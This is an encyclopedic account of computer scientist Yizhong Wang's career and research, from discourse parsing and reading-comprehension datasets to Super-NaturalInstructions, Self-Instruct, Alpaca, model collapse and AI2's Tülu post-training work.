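# Yizhong Wang: career and research, from Peking University to instruction tuning at the University of Washington and AI2

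## Education and early research in China, 2012 to 2019

Yizhong Wang (王义中) is a computer scientist who studies the data used to train language models to follow instructions. His best-known papers, Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct, date from his doctoral years at the University of Washington. Super-NaturalInstructions presents a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. Self-Instruct describes a method for training a language model on instruction data it generated itself. The University of Texas at Austin later appointed him assistant professor. Other researchers share his romanised name, so a paper's co-authors and affiliations can help confirm that it is his.

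A few terms recur throughout his work. A pretrained language model has learned only to predict text, by training on a very large amount of it. Given a question, it may just add more questions, since text could plausibly continue that way. Post-training is all the training that developers then do to make the model useful. One part is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on written instructions paired with good responses so that it follows new instructions too. Another part uses preference data, which are records of which of two responses a person or a model judged better. Synthetic data are training data written by a model instead of a person. Wang's research up to 2019 dealt with narrower systems, each built for a single job, such as analysing the structure of a document or answering questions about a passage.

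### Education and internships

According to his curriculum vitae of December 2024 (Wang, 2024), Wang studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University from 2012 to 2016. He joined Kenny Zhu's laboratory as a research assistant in February 2015, and Zhu also advised his bachelor's thesis. In September 2016 he began a master's degree at Peking University under Sujian Li, which he finished in June 2019.

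Wang spent more than half of his master's years on internships. He worked with Kai Liu and Yajuan Lyu at Baidu, the Chinese search company, from June 2017 to February 2018, and with Furu Wei at Microsoft Research Asia from May to September 2018. In October 2018, almost a year before he began his PhD in September 2019, he joined the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, where he worked with Matt Gardner and Sameer Singh until February 2019.

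### Discourse parsing at Peking University

Discourse parsing identifies how the parts of a document relate to each other. *A Two-Stage Parsing Method for Text-Level Discourse Analysis* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2017) follows Rhetorical Structure Theory, which divides a text into units of roughly a clause and joins neighbouring units by named relations such as contrast or attribution. The joined units form larger spans, which are joined in turn until one tree covers the whole document. Each join also marks which side carries the main point (the nucleus) and which supports it (the satellite), though sometimes both sides are equally important. In "the match stopped because it rained", the first clause is the nucleus and the second is a satellite that gives the cause. A parser therefore has to identify the spans, the nuclei and the names of the relations.

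One common kind of parser moves through the units from left to right, and a classifier chooses an action at each step. "Shift" puts the next unit on a stack, and "reduce" joins the top two items on the stack into a subtree. In earlier parsers of this kind, each reduce action also specified the nucleus pattern and the relation, so joining two spans with the left one as nucleus and a relation of contrast was a different action from the same join with another relation. With three nucleus patterns and 18 relations, there were more than 40 reduce actions. Many were too rare for a classifier to learn from the standard corpus, which had 347 training documents, all from the *Wall Street Journal*.

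To solve this, the parser works in two stages. The first builds the tree without naming any relations, which leaves only four actions, the rarest of which occurs 3,065 times in the training documents. The second names the relation at each join in the finished tree, using three separate classifiers for joins within a sentence, between sentences and between paragraphs. The last two classifiers also use the shape of the tree, because some relations tend to occur near its root.

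On the 38 test documents, the parser scored 86.0 out of 100 for spans, 72.4 for nuclei and 59.7 for relations. The best earlier results were 85.8, 71.1 and 61.6, and human annotators agreed with one another at 88.7, 77.7 and 65.8. The parser beat earlier ones very slightly on spans and more clearly on nuclei, but a 2014 parser by Yangfeng Ji and Jacob Eisenstein remained almost two points better at naming relations. Wang and colleagues also tested a one-stage version of their own system, which gives better evidence that splitting the work in two helps. That version scored 84.4 for spans and 70.7 for nuclei, 1.6 and 1.7 points below the two-stage parser, and it also scored lower for relations. All these figures assume that someone has already marked the clause boundaries correctly, a step that Wang, Li and Jingfeng Yang addressed in a separate 2018 paper. The five-page 2017 paper won an Outstanding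 Paper Award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### Reading comprehension at Baidu

At Baidu, Wang turned to reading comprehension, in which a system answers a question using a given text. In SQuAD, then the most popular test, crowd workers wrote questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, and every answer was a phrase copied from that paragraph. People who use a search engine ask other kinds of questions. In *DuReader*, He, Liu and colleagues (2017) sampled 1,000 questions from one day of Baidu's search logs and found that only 23.4% asked for a factual name, date or similar item. About a third asked for an opinion, such as whether learning Go improves intelligence.

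They built DuReader as a test made of such questions. It contains 200,000 questions from the logs, a million documents from Baidu Search and Baidu's question-and-answer site, and more than 420,000 answers that people wrote in their own words. About 800 workers and 52 experts spent 51,408 hours on it. Experts reviewed every answer, and other experts rechecked a 5% sample from each group of annotators. If a group's sample fell below 95% accuracy, the group had to revise its work.

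The team scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a text overlaps with a reference text, based on their longest common sequence of words (or characters, in DuReader). Two standard systems scored about 39, and a person scored 57.4. On yes-or-no questions, neither system scored above 7.5. The team pointed out that ROUGE-L has an obvious defect for these questions, because "You can do it" and "You can't do it" overlap almost entirely. They added a version of the score for yes-or-no questions that compares an answer only with reference answers of the same opinion. Wang is eighth of the 13 authors, and the dataset is better described as a Baidu project he contributed to than as his own.

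Wang was first author of the paper on the next model, *Multi-Passage Machine Reading Comprehension with Cross-Passage Answer Verification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018). A search engine returns several passages for one question, and each may contain something that looks like an answer. The model is based on the hypothesis that correct answers recur across passages and resemble one another, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another. For the paper's example question, "What is the difference between a mixed and pure culture?", one passage defines culture as a society's way of living, another mentions mixed economies, and four are about microbes.

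The model takes one candidate answer from each passage and gives it three scores:

- The boundary score is the probability that the answer starts and ends at those particular words.
- The content score averages, over the words of the candidate, the probability that each word belongs in an answer.
- The verification score depends on the other candidates. The model represents each candidate as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content, and compares it with the vectors from the other passages. It then gathers information from them, giving the most weight to those that are most similar.

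The three parts are trained together, and the model chooses the candidate with the highest product of scores. In the example, the wrong answer, which defines culture as a way of living, has a boundary score of 0.010 and a content score of 0.10, against 0.0058 and 0.091 for the best microbial answer. The wrong answer would win by almost two to one on those two scores alone. But the microbial answer wins overall because three other passages support it, giving it a verification score of 0.27 against 0.11.

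On MS-MARCO, an English test built from Bing searches, the model reached a ROUGE-L of 46.15, against 45.23 for the best earlier single system and 47 for people. On DuReader it reached 44.18, and about half of its roughly five-point gain over the baselines there came from a better way of choosing which paragraph to read. Cross-passage verification also helped, but it was not the largest improvement. Removing it lowered the score on MS-MARCO development data by 1.27 points, whereas removing a simple classifier for yes-or-no questions lowered it by 3.78. Questions from Baidu Search stayed difficult for some time. In *DuReader_robust* (2020), Jing Liu, Yu Hong and their co-authors found that even systems built on pretrained language models did poorly on a new set of them.

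### DROP and the numeracy study at AI2

By 2019 systems had matched people on the SQuAD reading test, yet many researchers doubted that the systems understood much of what they read. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a harder test called DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs). Its questions require a system to find several facts in a passage and then count, sort, add or subtract. One passage, for example, describes an American football game in which Matt Prater kicks a 43-yard field goal and John Kasay kicks three, from 39, 44 and 42 yards. To answer which kicker kicked the most field goals, a reader has to find all four kicks, group them by player, count each group and compare the counts. The correct answer is Kasay, but BiDAF, a standard reading system, answered Prater.

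To build the test, the team picked about 7,000 Wikipedia passages, many of them game summaries and history articles full of numbers, and paid crowd workers to write questions about them. BiDAF ran in the background, and workers could submit only questions that it got wrong. This produced 96,567 questions for about $60,000, including the cost of checking them.

The main score, F1, measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100 and falls to zero if a number is wrong. Among existing systems, Google's pretrained model BERT scored highest, at 32.7. The team's own system, NAQANet, reached 47.0. It could copy a phrase from the passage or the question, choose a count from 0 to 9, or mark each number in the passage to be added, subtracted or ignored and then compute the result. The human score of 96.4 came from the researchers themselves, who answered 560 of the questions.

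Models have since closed most of that gap of about 50 points. The three pretrained models compared in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 88.2, 88.6 and 88.7 on DROP before any post-training. The same models scored between 28 and 55 on a test of factual recall, so DROP no longer separates models that differ a good deal in ability. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to errors in the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked 250 DROP questions, removed 41 as badly posed and corrected the answers to 6. They traced 77% of the mistakes that models had made on the original questions to faults in the questions or the answer key. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) made no mistakes on the remaining 209 questions at its high-effort setting.

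The second AI2 paper followed from a puzzling result on DROP. NAQANet scored only 49 overall on the development questions but 89 on those about which of two things was larger, longer or earlier, although it had not been taught explicitly that 23 is more than 22. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), joint first authors Eric Wallace and Wang and their colleagues asked where that knowledge came from. They suspected it came from the embeddings, the vectors through which a system represents each word or number.

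To find out, they froze existing embeddings and trained a small network, called a probe, on top to do one of three tasks: pick the largest of five numbers, recover a number's value from its embedding, or add two numbers. They trained on 80% of the numbers in a range and tested on the other 20%. If the probe does well on numbers left out of its training, the embeddings must carry information about size. The table gives the share of correct answers on the first task, where guessing would get 20%.

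| Embedding | How it represents a number | Range 0–99 | Range 0–9,999 | Trained on 0–150, tested on 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | no information | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| GloVe | one vector per word | 90% | 72% | 21% |
| BERT | pieces of words | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| ELMo | single characters | 98% | 76% | 38% |
| Character network, untrained | single characters | 97% | 84% | 41% |
| Character network, trained on the task | single characters | 97% | 88% | 73% |

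Within the training range, the embeddings did encode the size of numbers. The untrained network's result is a reason for some caution. That network had learned nothing from text but still beat ELMo on the wide range, presumably because a number's digits already show its size. GloVe's result is more striking because GloVe treats "75" as a word like any other and could have learned its size only from the words that appear around it.

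Most of this performance collapsed outside the training range, as the last column shows. The networks also failed to recover a number's value. When they were trained on numbers from −500 to 500 and tested on numbers as far out as −2,000 and 2,000, the predictions with BERT stayed near the largest training value, while those with word2vec, a relative of GloVe, fell as the true number rose. NAQANet had the same weakness. When the researchers multiplied the numbers in DROP passages by a number between 11 and 100, its score on questions about the largest or smallest item dropped from 67.7 to 32.0. Adding training passages with altered numbers recovered part of the loss, roughly doubling the score on such questions when the numbers were large.

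In *Building the Data Foundation for Open and Sustainable AI Development*, a research statement from late in his PhD, Wang describes this work as the first to show numeracy in pretrained models. That claim is a little strong, since the 2019 paper acknowledges concurrent work on word vectors by Aakanksha Naik and colleagues, and *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) counts Naik's study among the pioneering ones. Wallace and Wang added tests of newer embeddings such as ELMo and BERT, and a probe that could detect more complicated patterns.

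Wang's work in these years connects to his later research mostly through dataset building. In his research statement, he lists DROP among the datasets he helped develop and says he "experienced firsthand" how hard data annotation is. He presents his work on synthetic data, including Self-Instruct, as a response to that difficulty. He does not mention DuReader there, but that project took more than 50,000 hours of human labour and probably also left him interested in less laborious ways of getting data.

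## Doctoral research at the University of Washington: Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct

According to Wang's curriculum vitae, he began his PhD at the University of Washington in September 2019 under Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Noah A. Smith. His early papers there, such as *Dataset Cartography* (2020) and *Probing Across Time* (2021), tracked models during training to see which examples were hard to learn and when the models acquired different kinds of knowledge. By 2022 he was working on instruction tuning.

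### Super-NaturalInstructions

By then, OpenAI had released InstructGPT, a version of its pretrained model GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions. OpenAI kept the training data private, so outside researchers could not tell how much the data contributed or what kind was worth collecting. In *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), Wang, Swaroop Mishra of Arizona State University and colleagues built a public collection of tasks (SuperNI) to study these questions. Wang and Mishra were joint first authors. The collection grew out of an earlier one of 61 tasks by Mishra and others.

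Every task has the same format. One of them comes from a dataset of negotiations between campers over supplies:

- The definition explains how to get from an input to an output. Here the model must answer "Yes" if the latest remark in the conversation is small talk and "No" otherwise.
- Positive examples show correct answers, with a short explanation. "I hope you have a wonderful camping trip" is small talk, so the answer is "Yes".
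- Negative examples show wrong answers and explain the mistake. "Yes" is wrong for "My item is food too", because the speaker is only negotiating.
- The instances are further inputs with acceptable outputs, which researchers use for training or testing.

Eighty-eight people contributed tasks through GitHub, some of them as part of a course at Arizona State. They adapted existing datasets or made up simple tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. One or two other contributors reviewed each submission, typically over four to six rounds, and crowd workers then commented on the English instructions. The final collection has 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with about five million instances. Wang gives the number of tasks as 1,676 in his research statement, but the paper has 1,616 throughout.

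The team then trained Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's pretrained model T5, on the collection. They used 757 English tasks for training and 119 others for testing, and left out any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. Each prompt contained the task definition and two positive examples. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 ROUGE-L, against 52.1 for InstructGPT, which is 16 times as large, and 45.0 for GPT-3. A T5 model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3, which the team treated as an estimate of the highest achievable score.

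This comparison favours Tk-Instruct, which was trained on hundreds of tasks in the same format. T0, another instruction-tuned model of the same size, scored only 32.3, and the team suspected that the unfamiliar prompt format was the reason. They also could not rule out that InstructGPT had an advantage, since OpenAI's private data might have included some of the test tasks.

The findings about what data to collect are more useful. The score rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. It also rose log-linearly with model size. Using more than 64 instances per task hardly helped. A much smaller T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost the same as a three-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 tasks (48.4). When the prompt contained only the task definition, the three-billion-parameter model scored 45.0, and adding two positive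 examples raised this to 54.3. Negative examples added nothing further, and explanations lowered the score to 52.6.

According to Wang, Google and Meta used SuperNI to build some of their early large models. Its main weakness is that most of its tasks came from problems language researchers already worked on, and they lean towards English and short answers.

### How Self-Instruct works

If the variety of tasks matters more than the number of examples, someone has to keep thinking of new tasks, which is slow and expensive when people do it. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used the original GPT-3 to generate tasks instead. This model had no instruction tuning, but it had been trained on a great deal of web text and could produce requests unlike the usual research tasks, such as filling in an application form.

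The method has six steps, which one of the generated tasks can illustrate:

1. The researchers and their labmates write 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked instance. These start the task pool.
2. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 generated earlier. It lists them as Tasks 1 to 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and leaves Task 9 blank. GPT-3 continues the list. One of its instructions was "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels."
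3. GPT-3 sees 31 labelled examples and decides whether the new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of answers. The vowel task is not.
4. GPT-3 writes instances. For the vowel task it writes the input first (the word "hello") and then the output ("Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2"). This order works badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences. For classification tasks it therefore writes the label first and then an input to match.
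5. The program filters the results. A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second version of the vowel task that asked about consonants would share 11 of its 12 words, score about 0.92 and drop out. The program also removes instructions that mention images or graphs, and instances that give different outputs for the same input.
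6. After many rounds of steps 2 to 5, the researchers fine-tune GPT-3 on the surviving data. They vary the layout of the prompts so that the model does not come to depend on one format.

Generating the data cost about $600 and fine-tuning another $338. At the same time, Or Honovich and colleagues developed a similar method, *Unnatural Instructions*, but they took their seeds from SuperNI and generated their data with a version of InstructGPT.

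### Results and limitations

The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that the instruction made sense in 92% of cases, but the output was correct in only 58%, and everything was valid in 54%. In one failure, GPT-3 answered the question "What is your salary?" with a fragment of Python code. The team argued that many faulty examples were still partly right or in the right format, and could therefore teach a model how to respond.

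They tested this first on the 119 English SuperNI tasks. The prompts now contained only the definition, with no worked examples.

| Model | Training after pretraining | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | the data behind T0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | OpenAI's private data | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | SuperNI training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct data and SuperNI training tasks | 51.6 |

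The 33-point gain probably came mostly from teaching GPT-3 to do tasks when asked, rather than from new ability. Without worked examples, the original model tended to produce repetitive text and fail to stop when it should. With two worked examples in the prompt, the same model had scored 45.0 in the SuperNI paper, more than it scored after Self-Instruct, so it could already do many of these tasks. This would also explain why training on data that was barely half correct did so little harm, and why the gain on SuperNI levelled off after only a few hundred instructions.

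SuperNI tests models on research tasks, so the team also wrote 252 requests a user might make, such as drafting emails or writing code. Two of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model produced them. GPT-3 with Self-Instruct gave an acceptable answer almost as often as InstructGPT-001, five percentage points behind, and did far better than GPT-3 trained on SuperNI or on the T0 data. InstructGPT-002 and 003 did better still. The Self-Instruct model wrote a sensible list of the pros and cons of remote working, but when asked for a work ticket about a new employee's first days, it wrote a message asking a manager how the process worked.

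This second test matters more for judging the method, because it shows that the generated tasks prepared a model for ordinary requests better than SuperNI did. But it may slightly favor Self-Instruct, because members of the same group wrote the seeds and the test requests and rated the responses. The seeds also resemble these requests more closely than they resemble SuperNI's instructions (an average overlap of 0.34 against 0.21).

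On the same 252 requests, performance improved as the training data grew to about 16,000 instructions, then changed little. Improving the quality of the data helped more than adding to it, with a gain of 10 percentage points when the team kept the generated instructions and inputs but had InstructGPT-003 rewrite the outputs.

Wang and colleagues named three limitations of Self-Instruct. It probably helps most with kinds of requests that are common in the pretraining text. It may work best with large models, which many researchers cannot afford to train. It may also amplify the model's social biases, because the model is trained on its own output. They had already seen a mild form of this in the lopsided labels for classification tasks.

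### Alpaca and the imitation debate

In March 2023, a Stanford team used Self-Instruct to make Alpaca, a cheap instruction-following model (Taori, Gulrajani et al., 2023). They took the 175 seeds from Self-Instruct, simplified the pipeline, and generated 52,000 examples with text-davinci-003 (OpenAI's name for InstructGPT-003). They then fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's pretrained model LLaMA on these examples. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on the Self-Instruct test requests, without knowing which model had produced which response. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

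Alpaca used the Self-Instruct pipeline for a different purpose. In the original experiment, GPT-3 was trained on its own outputs, with outside help only from the seed tasks and the filters. Alpaca was a small model trained to copy a larger one, which OpenAI had already trained with human help. Such copying passes on the benefits of that human work, but the teacher's ability roughly limits the student's. It also raises legal questions, since OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. This was one reason the Stanford team limited Alpaca to academic research. Wang credits Self-Instruct with inspiring both lines of work, and his own test with rewritten outputs already involved copying a stronger model.

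The price alarmed some people concerned with AI safety. In the LessWrong forum discussion *alpaca a strong open source instruction following model*, one participant quoted the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought people did not realise "what a big deal" such cheap retraining was. Another commenter worried that synthetic datasets would replace human text and "drift away from humanity".

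But it was not clear how much Alpaca had copied from its teacher. It made up facts more often, such as giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined the question with a larger set of models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. (Eric Wallace had been Wang's joint first author on the numeracy study.) The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, or pieces of text, from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

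Tests of knowledge gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the scores were:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation made both models worse at factual questions, though they sounded much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers had rewarded a confident, well-organised style and missed the errors. They also suggested that imitation may teach a weak model to guess, because it trains the model to state facts it does not know. They thought open developers would gain more from better pretrained models than from more imitation.

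This is a strong reason not to take Alpaca's 90 to 89 result at face value, since that result also compared overall impressions. It is a weaker objection to Self-Instruct, which Gudibande and colleagues list as another example of imitation. The main Self-Instruct model had no stronger teacher, and the method was meant to draw out knowledge already in the model. Gudibande and colleagues endorse that use, and say imitation works well when the pretrained model is strong and the aim is to avoid paying for human-written data. They produced their 6,000 targeted examples with a small version of the same method, having ChatGPT expand ten seed questions.

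Gudibande and colleagues also acknowledged that a far larger and more varied set of imitation data might close the gap, though they doubted it was practical. Developers have since tried much larger sets. In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on post-training, Nathan Lambert estimates that Alpaca's data came to about 10 million tokens and that OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has about 10 billion. The OpenThoughts 3 figure is more than 60 times the largest amount that Gudibande and colleagues tried.

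### Model collapse

A different objection concerns training models repeatedly on model output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described a process they called model collapse, in which each generation of models loses some of the variety in the original data.

The basic cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand uses a rare expression, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 sentences. The chance that the sample lacks the expression is (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37%. If it does, a model that learns only from that sample has no evidence that the expression exists, and neither does any model trained on its output. Rare things therefore disappear first. Errors in how each model fits its data add to the loss.

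Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then training each new generation on text produced by the previous one. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. But when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, the models got only slightly worse.

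Later work emphasized that last result. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and their co-authors pointed out that the standard experiment discards the old data with each generation. When they instead added each generation's output to the existing data, collapse did not occur. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that this holds even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, so a fixed share of real data, though enough to prevent collapse, is not necessary.

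*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this. It proves, for a simplified kind of model, that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to nothing. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can be enough to stop further progress. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and his co-authors mean error that grows without limit over the generations, while the proof concerns a mixture that does worse than real data would. Both can be true, since a model trained on synthetic data may be somewhat worse than one trained on an equal amount of perfect human data, yet not keep getting worse over the generations. The proof also covers any data that differ from the real distribution. It is little help in deciding whether a developer with limited human data should add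 carefully filtered synthetic data to it.

Self-Instruct differs greatly from the loop Shumailov and colleagues studied. It trains the model once, six of the eight instructions in each generation prompt come from people, and the filter removes near copies. Its data could still lack rare kinds of request, the first limitation Wang's team named.

### Synthetic data in 2026

Lambert, who has worked with Wang on AI2's Tülu models, calls model collapse "an outdated worry". He says it mostly affects a single model that trains on its own unfiltered output, and that developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teachers, and removing duplicates and poor examples. *Context Collapse* is more cautious, arguing that careful accumulation can prevent the worst outcomes but that synthetic data still cause problems as models grow. Current practice supports Lambert on the main point, since developers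 now use synthetic data in almost every part of post-training without the catastrophic decline that the strongest version of the theory predicts.

Lambert says synthetic data have "largely won" for instruction data, because strong models now write better responses at scale than most people do. He also says synthetic data only worked in post-training once models as good as GPT-4 arrived. That claim is too strong if it includes Self-Instruct, which clearly improved GPT-3. But only 54% of the examples GPT-3 generated were fully valid, and a model with that error rate could not have supplied reliable data for harder skills.

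Most of this data comes from stronger models, as Alpaca's did. The developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to copy, so they have returned to the problem of how a model can learn from itself. In one recent method, a model produces an answer with the help of a hint and then trains to give that answer without it. Lambert's example is Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor. A judge looks for common bugs in the model's work and inserts a hint where it finds one, and the model learns to avoid the mistake without the hint. In his Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Zitong Yang (2026) applied self-generated data to pretraining. Starting from a fixed amount of human text, his model improved by training on text it had generated, with no instruction-tuned model as a teacher.

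It is less clear whether models can replace people in producing preference data. Academic studies have found that judgments from models work about as well as those from people and cost less than a cent each, compared with a dollar or more for a human judgment. But Lambert reports that leading companies still treat their human judgments as a competitive advantage. Wang later worked at AI2 on HyPER, a method for deciding which judgments should come from people.

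## Work with AI2: Tülu, OLMo and the choice between human and model feedback

During his PhD, Wang returned twice to AI2, where he had interned in 2018 and 2019. According to his CV, he was a part-time intern with Tushar Khot and Ashish Sabharwal from December 2020 to May 2021, and a student researcher with Daniel Khashabi and Pradeep Dasigi from January 2023.

In the second post he worked on two families of models, OLMo and Tülu. AI2 pretrains the OLMo models itself and releases their data, code and weights. It builds the Tülu models from pretrained models that other organisations have released, mostly Meta's Llama, and publishes everything about the post-training it adds. Outsiders can therefore inspect all of OLMo's training data, but only the post-training data for Tülu. Wang says that he started and co-led the Tülu series and co-led post-training for OLMo, which reused what the team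 had learned from Tülu. He is tenth in the long author list of the first OLMo paper, which won the Best Theme Paper award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### The first Tülu paper

By mid-2023, some developers were advertising their open chatbots as comparable to ChatGPT, though most had tested them on only a few tasks, often with another model as the judge. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (a tülu is a hybrid camel), Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared the available instruction datasets and models on a much wider set of tests. Wang was joint first author with Hamish Ivison, a junior researcher at AI2 whom he was mentoring.

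The team fine-tuned pretrained models of 6.7 to 65 billion parameters on 12 datasets. Researchers had adapted some of the datasets, such as SuperNI, from existing language tasks, and volunteers or company employees had written others from scratch. Models had generated several more, including Self-Instruct and Alpaca. ShareGPT consisted of chatbot conversations that users had posted online.

The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. AlpacaEval, the open-ended test, uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of text-davinci-003. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. The average also includes a general reasoning test.

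| Training data | Knowledge | Maths | Multilingual | Coding | Open-ended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – | – |
| SuperNI | 49.7 | 4.0 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 20.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| Flan V2 (research tasks) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
| CoT (step-by-step reasoning) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
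| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Mix of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

No dataset was best at everything. Examples of step-by-step reasoning helped most with maths, while ShareGPT was best for open-ended requests but damaged the model's ability in other languages. Wang's two datasets, SuperNI and Self-Instruct, had the lowest averages of the 12, although SuperNI gave the best multilingual score. The team blamed Self-Instruct's low average on the poor quality of its data, which came from a weaker model than the later synthetic sets. GPT4-Alpaca, a descendant of Self-Instruct with answers from GPT-4, did far better.

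The mix of seven datasets had the best average, and the team called the LLaMA models they trained on it Tülu. The choice of pretrained model mattered at least as much as the data. With the same mix and about seven billion parameters, Meta's older OPT averaged 22.2, LLaMA 38.3 and Llama 2 45.7. Llama 2 was pretrained on two trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion.

The largest Tülu model averaged 56.7, which is 78% of ChatGPT's 72.3 and 65% of GPT-4's 86.9. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 87% and 73%, but these use the best model for each test, and no single model did that well. The gap to ChatGPT was widest in coding (49.4 against 88.4). Tülu was slightly ahead of ChatGPT on the multilingual test, contrary to the paper's claim that it trailed in every setting.

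These results agree with those of Gudibande and colleagues, who found at about the same time that imitation had not brought open models level with ChatGPT. But Wang's team was more hopeful. Because the datasets had such different effects, they argued that data copied from stronger models could still bring large gains if it covered a wide enough range of skills.

They also found a problem with using GPT-4 as a judge. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the AlpacaEval score had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens per answer. Long, varied answers may often be better, but GPT-4's scores could also fail to reflect real differences in ability. GPT-4 scored the seven-billion-parameter Tülu above a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data, while the 18 researchers and students who rated answers found the larger model's acceptable more often.

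### Learning from preferences: Tülu 2 and Tülu 2.5

The first Tülu models learned only from example answers. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), again with Ivison and Wang as joint first authors, describes Tülu 2, which added training on preference data using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, while discouraging the model from moving too far from where it started.

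At 70 billion parameters, this was the largest DPO-trained model that anyone had publicly released. DPO raised its AlpacaEval score from 86.6 to 95.1 and barely changed its knowledge score. Its multilingual score fell from 53.6 to 35.8, probably because the preference data were mostly in English, and that drop lowered its overall average from 73.8 to 72.1. Its answers also became about 40% longer. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may be due to length, since the judge seems to give longer answers higher scores.

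Tülu 2 also had a new instruction mix, with about 326,000 examples instead of 490,000. The smaller mix raised the average score by 13% for the seven-billion-parameter model but by 1% for the largest, which suggests that strong pretrained models depend less on the quality of their instruction data.

The Tülu 2.5 paper, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and more complicated method. Ivison led the paper and Wang was second author.

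In DPO, the model learns directly from the stored pairs. Let *c* be the change in the log-probability of the preferred response since training began, and *r* the change for the rejected one. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(β(*c* − *r*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and β is a constant. At the start, *c* and *r* are both 0, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises *c* to 2 and lowers *r* to −3, the loss falls to about 0.47.

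PPO adds a stage in which developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which can score any response. The main model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This lets the model learn from its own current responses, and developers can add prompts for which nobody has collected preferences.

On five datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points. It was better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety and reasoning, and worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). The choice of data made a much larger difference. The team trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, and its average score, initially 56.8, ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 after training. Scores on factual questions stayed within about a point of one another, so hardly any of the difference came from new knowledge.

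The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which a model rated each response separately for qualities such as helpfulness. The worst was a 2024 set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, and the researchers suggested that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

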